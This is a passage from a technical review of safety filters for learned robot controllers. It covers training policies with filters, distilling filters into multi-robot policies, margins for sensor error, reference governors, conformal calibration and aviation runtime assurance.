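With equal roles, the strongest opponent's win rate against S2C was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. For the other policies, the gap was 54 to 75 points. But the opponents came only from the nine methods in the tournament, so one trained specifically to beat S2C could expose weaknesses that these did not.

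A real robot then played ten rounds in each role against a person. S2C succeeded in seven rounds in each role, and was safe in eight as attacker and nine as defender. The best competing method succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender. The competing methods played without a filter in these rounds, so the trials do not separate the benefit of having a filter from the benefit of training with it.

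### Dependence on the filter

A policy that trains with a filter can come to rely on it. In the example with rewards of 5, 8 and 8, holding speed and speeding up are equally good proposals, because the filter replaces speeding up with holding speed. A policy that always proposes speeding up is therefore optimal while the filter is in place, but it would be dangerous if the filter were removed.

A filter that picks the nearest safe action sends many different unsafe proposals to the same point on the boundary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. These proposals all earn the same reward, so the policy gets no information about how unsafe each one was. The problem is worse when engineers build the filter into the policy network and train through it, because a small change to an unsafe proposal may then leave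 the output unchanged and provide no learning signal. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used a simulated quadcopter to measure this dependence. The quadcopter had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so the policy could not follow the figure perfectly without leaving the area. The table gives the average return, out of a maximum of 250.

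| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, correction penalty × 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty × 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty × 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty × 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy that flew best with the filter was almost useless without it. Making the penalty ten times larger removed this dependence on average and lowered return by only about 3 points. The filter was still needed, because every policy broke the limits in flight without it.

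Training with the filter also reduced *chattering*, in which a policy keeps pushing against a limit and the filter keeps pushing it back. The chattering score, which measures how abruptly the motor commands change, fell from 16.4 to 7.5 with a penalty weight of 1. However, penalising the policy for breaking the limits while training it without a filter is much simpler, and it achieved most of the gain. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added the filter to a policy trained this way, its return was 210.3 and its chattering score was 4.7. The pattern was similar on a real quadcopter, where the returns were 264 for the plain policy, 312 for one penalised for violations and 316 for the best one trained with the filter. Part of the harm from adding an override only after training may therefore come from policies that never learned where the limits were.

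In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train policies with a barrier filter in place so that the filter can be removed afterwards. During training, the filter corrects the policy's actions, and the reward favours proposed actions that already meet the barrier condition. A real humanoid robot running the resulting policies avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter.

### Copying the filter into a team's policy

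Removing the filter is more attractive for a team of robots, because a joint filter needs every robot's state and proposed action, and the number of pairs to check grows with the square of the team's size. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), the joint calculation for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available for each decision, while the filter-free policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot at any team size.

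Gadipudi and colleagues also found that three simulated robots trained with a filter by a standard algorithm collided in 98% of episodes when the filter was simply removed. One cause was action aliasing, and another was that the filter had prevented near-collisions during training, so the policy had no practice at getting out of them.

Their remedy has two parts. When the robots move, the policy learns only from the actions they execute, which the filter has already corrected. The policy also trains on artificial states in which robots are close to a wall, an obstacle or each other. The filter calculates the right action for each state, and the policy learns to copy it. This *distillation* requires no dangerous movement because no robot has to enter those states.

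Gadipudi and colleagues tested the policies with one robot and with three, and each robot sensed only its nearby surroundings. There were no collisions in 600 one-robot episodes or 1,200 three-robot episodes, though the true collision rate with three robots could still be as high as about 0.25%. For comparison, they adapted Yang and colleagues' method from one robot to several. When the three robots had limited acceleration, the adapted method collided in 23% and 44% of episodes with local sensing, and a version that sensed the whole scene collided in 67%. The adapted method was a weak baseline in crowded scenes, where it reached at most 13% of its goals even with the filter still running.

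Most of the safety came from copying the filter. Without copying, policies trained with the new learning method still collided in 8% of episodes in the hardest setting. Policies trained only to copy, with no reward, had no collisions and reached nearly as many goals as those trained with the full method. These policies therefore had to imitate the filter directly, including in situations it normally prevents, because practising with it was not enough to teach them what it did.

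Gadipudi and colleagues trained policies with three robots and ran them on larger teams without further training. Teams of up to eight robots had no collisions. When starts and goals were random, the collision rate stayed below 1% with up to 16 robots and reached 3.3% with 20. When all the robots started on a circle and had to cross its centre, collisions appeared in teams of more than 12.

The policies also sometimes failed in smaller teams. With a view of the whole scene, three robots among four obstacles collided in 7% to 8% of episodes because they cut through narrow gaps too closely. Robots with local sensing waited instead, and 5% to 7% of them did not reach their goals. In 18 flights with real quadcopters, two aircraft touched once, when the policy directed them towards each other in a narrow opening. Tracking errors did not cause the contact, so a filter still checking the commands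 might have prevented it.

Distillation gives up the filter's separate guarantee, since safety now depends on how well the policy copied the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues instead bound the effect of copying errors. If the policy never approaches an obstacle more than ν metres per second faster than the filter would allow, its distance to the obstacle can fall short of the filter's safety margin by at most ν/k metres, where k sets how strictly the filter slows an approach. With k at 3 per second and a margin of 0.075 m, there is no collision if ν stays below 0.225 m/s.

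That bound applies to robots that can change velocity instantly. For robots with limited acceleration, an extra term can use up most of the margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues relied on tests of those robots, which included all the larger teams and real flights. They can also use the average copying error to put an upper limit on the chance of a collision, but only if the artificial states cover the situations the robots later meet. Those states may not cover a crowd of 20 around a new kind of obstacle, for example.

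### Retraining, access and accurate states

Training with the filter requires more than adding a safety layer to a finished policy. Engineers need access to the policy's parameters, a simulator or a safe place to practise, and a reward that measures the task. A company that buys a robot policy may have none of these. Many robot-arm policies are trained on human demonstrations without a reward, so they would need a different kind of training.

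How much the filter slows training depends on the simulator. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simplest simulation, each training step took five times as long with the filter, but the policy reached a good score in 2.5 times fewer steps, so reaching that score took about twice as long. In a more detailed simulation, where the filter accounted for a smaller share of the computation, each step took only about 15% longer.

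Joint tuning is much easier for a simple controller with only a few adjustable numbers. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) simulates the machine with the filter in place from a sample of starting states and adjusts those numbers to reduce the average loss. For linear controllers, this can remove the undesired equilibria that a filter creates.

If engineers cannot retrain the policy, they can train the filter instead. Autenrieb and colleagues did this with their learned estimate of future corrections. They prove that errors in the estimate cannot make the filter unsafe, as long as every safe state has a permitted action. The errors can still make the filter correct more than necessary, and the proof sets no fixed limit on how much.

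Accurate state information is harder to supply. The theorems assume that the filter receives the true state, and in the main simulations it received the true state or a close approximation. When Wu and colleagues' robot played against a person, a tracking system with two base stations located them both. If a filter receives exact positions during training and wrong ones later, it will intervene at moments the policy has not learned to handle.

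This leaves the drone comparison unresolved. Zongo and Wei's policy had never trained with their override, which may be another reason for the override's poor results. They could train the same policy with the override active and with simulated position errors, then compare it with observation correction at the same error levels. For a fair test, the policy that receives corrected observations should also train with its own safety layer active.

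## What each design can guarantee

Most safety proofs for overrides assume that the safety layer knows the true state. When the state is uncertain, engineers can still prove that an override is safe by adding a margin that covers the estimation error. Proofs also exist for layers that change a controller's inputs, but these depend on knowing how the controller will respond, which is hard to predict when the controller is a trained network.

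### Barrier filters with a margin for sensor error

An override remains safe under uncertainty if it executes only actions that would be safe in every state the reading allows. Testing all those states at every control cycle is usually impractical, so Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replaced the test with a single stricter condition. For a machine that moves continuously, an ordinary barrier filter requires

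rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The *measurement-robust* version calculates both sides from the estimated state and demands a surplus:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh + ε(c₁ + c₂‖a‖)

Here ε is the largest possible estimation error and ‖a‖ is the size of the command. The constant c₂ limits how much a command's effect on the margin can vary with the state, and c₁ limits how much the rest of the condition can. Large commands may need a larger surplus because an error in the estimated state also makes their effect uncertain.

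In the earlier car example, driving at v metres per second always closes the gap by v metres each second, so c₂ is zero. The condition reduces to

v ≤ γ(h − ε)

This is the same as subtracting the largest possible error from the reading. Suppose again that the sensor reads 20 m too long, giving 70 m when the true gap is 50 m. The policy proposes 12 m/s every second, γ is 0.5 and the car must stay 30 m away. The ordinary filter limits the speed to 20 m/s in the first second and 14 m/s in the next, so the car continues at 12 m/s and the true gap falls to 26 m. With ε at 20 m, the robust filter limits the speed to 10, 5 and 2.5 m/s in the first three seconds. The true gap is then 32.5 m, and it never falls below 30 m.

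If the sensor is accurate, the robust filter keeps the car at least 50 m away, which is 20 m more than necessary. The filter can also leave a car that cannot reverse with no permitted speed. At a reading of 40 m, for example, the formula gives a limit of −5 m/s.

Dean and colleagues derive the largest error at which some command always meets the condition, assuming commands have no size limit. The machine can tolerate more error where commands strongly affect the margin, or where it would stay safe without them. Engineers can use this result to decide where a learned perception system needs the most training images. But the proof needs a limit on the error in every state, and machine learning researchers usually report average errors.

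The method's first test was on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A model trained on 800 camera images estimated its position and tilt, and the filter assumed a maximum error of 0.2. The ordinary filter let the vehicle leave its safe range of tilt, and the robust filter kept it inside. The error in the robust filter's run reached 0.201, so the guarantee did not strictly apply.

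Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, repeated the comparison on a real Segway that found its position by camera. A driver commanded it forward at 1 m/s, and the filter had to stop it before a fixed line. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line while the true position crossed it. When the filter allowed for 0.4 m of error, both positions stayed behind the line. The researchers estimated some constants in the condition by sampling simulated states, so the proof covers the real vehicle only if those samples included the worst case.

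*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) presents an alternative filter that engineers can design without knowing the size of the error. Its surplus is k₁y + k₂y², where y measures how strongly commands affect h. The machine stays in its safe set if the error is small, and goes only a limited distance outside it if the error is somewhat larger. Engineers still need the size of the error to know which guarantee applies. If commands have no size limit, this filter exists whenever an ordinary barrier filter does, which is not true of measurement-robust filters.

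The drawback is again that the robot behaves cautiously. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor 2 m wide, with a target path that swung beyond both walls. With k₁ and k₂ set to 2 and only a small error, the robot stayed close to the middle of the corridor instead of following the path. Very large values of k₁ and k₂ also make the commands react sharply to tiny changes in the estimate, so the filter can tolerate less error.

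*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) reduces this caution by adjusting the constants as the robot moves, raising k₁ only near a boundary. A simpler version that calculated the constants from h with a fixed formula violated the safety constraint when the error varied over time.

### Estimating the state and planning around the error

One reading may leave part of the state unknown. A position sensor, for example, does not measure speed. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, combine a predictive filter with an *observer*, an algorithm that estimates the full state from past readings, past commands and a model of the machine. The observer also keeps a limit on its own error, which in its simplest form follows the rule

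next limit = ρ × current limit + effect of disturbances

where ρ is less than 1. Suppose ρ is 0.67, as in their simulation, and disturbances can add 1 m of error per step. An initial limit of 20 m falls to 14.4 m, then to 10.6 m, and eventually settles at about 3 m. The filter can therefore become less cautious as readings accumulate.

The filter plans from the estimated state and tightens the constraints along the plan enough to cover the estimation error and future disturbances. Brunke and colleagues prove that the machine never breaks its constraints, whatever the policy proposes, if a valid plan exists at the start. The proof also requires a correct limit on the initial estimation error, bounded disturbances and an observer whose error shrinks as described.

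The filter was tested on one simulated system, a weight on a spring whose position was measurable but whose speed was not. The proposed commands followed a sine wave that would have pushed the weight out of bounds, but the filter kept it within bounds for all 60 steps.

### Changing the command to a controller with a known response

Many machines have a controller that follows a command such as a target position or speed. A *reference governor* changes this command and lets the controller do the rest. It is a kind of input correction, and engineers can prove that it is safe. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, give the classical formula. If r is the desired command and v_prev is the one in force, the governor sends

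v = v_prev + κ(r − v_prev)

where κ is between 0 and 1. The governor predicts what the machine would do if the command stayed at v, and uses the largest κ for which the prediction breaks no constraint.

Suppose a robot arm is at rest at 0 cm, the desired position is 100 cm, and there is a wall at 108 cm. The arm's controller overshoots every change of position by 20%, so a full command of 100 cm would take the arm to 120 cm, past the wall. If the governor sends a fraction κ of the full command, the arm peaks at 120κ cm. The largest safe κ is therefore 0.9, and the governor sends 90 cm. The arm peaks at 108 cm, just reaching the wall, and settles at 90 cm. Moving the remaining 10 cm would overshoot by only 2 cm, so the governor can then send the full command.

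As long as the prediction model stays the same, the governor can always keep its previous command (κ = 0), because it has already predicted that doing so would be safe. Oveissi and Goel update their model as the system runs, so a command that was acceptable a moment ago may become unacceptable. Their governor then searches more widely and, if it finds no acceptable command, sends the one with the smallest predicted violation. They offer no guarantee for this version.

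A governor also needs a margin when the state is uncertain. In *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications*, Castroviejo-Fernandez, Li and colleagues (2024) note that the set of safe commands shrinks as the assumed disturbances grow, and may become empty. For machines with linear dynamics, their method estimates slowly changing disturbances and compensates for them. The remaining error can shrink over time, which makes more commands available.

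A governor can enforce safety constraints even when the controller's inner workings are unknown. *Safe Learning Reference Governor* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a governor that treats the machine and its controller as a black box and learns from experience how far it can safely change the command. The paper proves that the governor keeps to the constraints even while learning, and tests it on simulated fuel trucks that could roll over as their load sloshed.

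The proof requires that the machine settle into a single state for each constant command, wherever it starts, and that there be a known limit on how much its response can change when the command or starting state changes. The robot policies in *DERAIL* that continued a task after the instruction "remain still" would fail the first requirement.

### Enlarging obstacles by a calibrated amount

All these guarantees require knowing how wrong an estimate can be. For a learned perception system, engineers can work this out with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound future ones.

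Suppose engineers measure a system's largest error in each of 99 rooms and sort the results. If a new room comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least an 85% chance that it is no larger than the 85th smallest of the original 99. For N rooms and an acceptable failure rate ε, the limit is the error at place

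(N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

in the list, counting from the smallest.

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applied this to a four-legged robot that had to cross a room without hitting any chairs. An existing neural network drew boxes around the chairs it detected, but the boxes did not always cover them. For each calibration room, the researchers found the smallest enlargement that made the boxes cover every chair from every viewpoint in a fixed sample.

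The limit is based on the worst viewpoint because enlarging the boxes changes the robot's route, and therefore what it sees. A limit based on the views along the old route might not hold on the new one. An 85% guarantee required enlarging the boxes by 0.73 m on each side, compared with 0.02 m for a version that averaged over viewpoints.

An extra 0.73 m around every chair could block a room, so the robot combines its views. It treats a spot as occupied only if every view has placed that spot inside an enlarged box. If the boxes cover the real chairs in every view, the area where the boxes overlap covers the chairs too. The robot can treat more of the floor as free without weakening the guarantee.

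The robot hit nothing in 100 simulated rooms, although it reached its goal slightly less often than with the other perception methods. The researchers then tested it in 30 real layouts with four to eight chairs each, and it avoided collisions in 90% of them. With the averaging version, it mistook occupied space for free space in every layout and hit a chair in half of them.

With thirty trials, the true safety rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%, so the result is consistent with the 85% guarantee but does not confirm it. The guarantee assumes that the chairs do not move, that the robot knows its own position, and that new rooms resemble the simulated rooms used for calibration.

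Many uses would need a guarantee much higher than 85%. The formula requires at least 99 calibration rooms for a 99% guarantee and 999 for 99.9%, and the enlargement would have to cover much rarer errors.

In *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, Dong, Wu and Fang (2026) surround each obstacle with an ellipse, enlarge it by a calibrated factor and pass it to a barrier filter. They tested this on a simulated vehicle. Their guarantee applies to each obstacle separately, so if each ellipse has a 95% chance of covering its obstacle, the chance that ten ellipses all do so could be as low as 50%. Dixit and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on whole rooms.

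### What a proof for an opaque policy would need

Zongo and Wei concede that a policy with corrected inputs has no safety proof of its own. To construct one, an engineer would have to establish two conditions at every decision:

(A) The corrected observation is at least as dangerous as the true state.

(B) The action the policy chooses for the corrected observation is also safe in every less dangerous state that might be the true one.

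Calibration can support condition A, with a stated probability of error. But A makes sense only if one state is clearly more dangerous than another. That is usually true of the gap to a single vehicle ahead, but not of a drone between two neighbours, because any error that brings the drone closer to one takes it further from the other.

Condition B is easy to meet in a room full of chairs because a path that avoids the enlarged chairs also avoids the real ones, and Dixit and colleagues use a planner that stays within the space marked as free. It is harder to meet in traffic, where reacting to an exaggerated danger can itself cause an accident.

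Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead. A second car is 15 m behind at the same speed. Its driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 50 m and the second car never comes closer than 9 m to it.

Suppose a safety layer allows for sensor error by reporting the obstacle at 30 m. Condition A holds, because the report makes the situation look worse than it is. The policy brakes at 8 m/s² to stop within 25 m, and the second car hits the policy's car from behind after about two seconds. Condition B fails, although the policy's response was reasonable for the input it received. If the obstacle had been 30 m away, no amount of braking would have avoided both collisions.

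An override that assumed a distance of 30 m would also brake hard, but its designer can include the car behind in the safety formula and calculate when the two requirements conflict. A trained policy has no such formula. Engineers could check its actions over a fine grid of distances and speeds if it takes only a few numbers as input, but a policy that uses camera images has too many possible inputs for this.

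Experiments suggest that B can fail badly. In tests by Das and colleagues, for example, quadcopters collided far more often than with no safety layer when edits to the policy's activations exaggerated danger too much.

### Correcting first and overriding last

Engineers can combine the two designs, though Zongo and Wei did not try this with their drones. The policy responds to the corrected observation, and the override replaces its action only if that action fails the safety check. If the override uses one of the robust filters above, the safety proof comes from the override and does not require condition B.

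Correcting the input is still useful because it lets the policy react before the override is needed. In the car example, a policy given the shorter gap might slow down smoothly from further away, so the filter would never have to act.

The combination does not protect against an error that both layers share. If each allows for 20 m of error and the sensor overestimates the gap by 30 m, the policy and the override both act on an estimate that is still too long. Giving the override a separate sensor would reduce this risk. The override also has to cover every relevant danger. If it does not account for the car behind, for example, it will let the policy brake dangerously in front of that car.

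The work by Dixit and colleagues comes closest to testing this combination. Their guarantee requires a planner with its own safety filter, which rejects movements that could lead to a collision, so the robot had both a corrected input and an override. The two versions they compared on the real robot differed in how much they enlarged the boxes, and collisions fell from half of the layouts to at most a tenth. The filter could not prevent collisions when it worked from a wrong map.

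Brunke and colleagues also designed their system to give the estimated state to both the policy and the filter. But the sine-wave commands in their simulation did not depend on the state, so the test could not show whether a better input helps. A simple hand-written controller drove the real Segway. None of these experiments used a trained policy, so they do not show how often a trained policy would need the override after receiving corrected inputs.

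### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this kind of safety layer *run time assurance*. In the approach Hobbs and colleagues describe, the main controller can be too complex to verify, but engineers must be able to verify the monitor, the fallback and the switching mechanism. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft with complex functions, follows the same principle. The more serious the accident the safety layer has to prevent, the stronger the evidence it needs.

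Observation correction alone would be hard to certify in this way, because the unverified policy still produces the final command. In a combined design, the safety case would have to rest on the override. The correction could make the override intervene less often, but engineers would have to verify the override as if the correction were absent. They would also need evidence that errors in the override's own sensor data stay within the limit its proof assumes.

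A safety layer should also avoid unnecessary interventions. The designers of the F-16's ground-collision system put doing no harm and not impeding the pilot ahead of preventing crashes, so the system takes control only when a crash is imminent. This limits how much margin designers can add for sensor error. If the system allowed for an altitude error of several hundred feet, it would pull the aircraft up during ordinary low-level flying.
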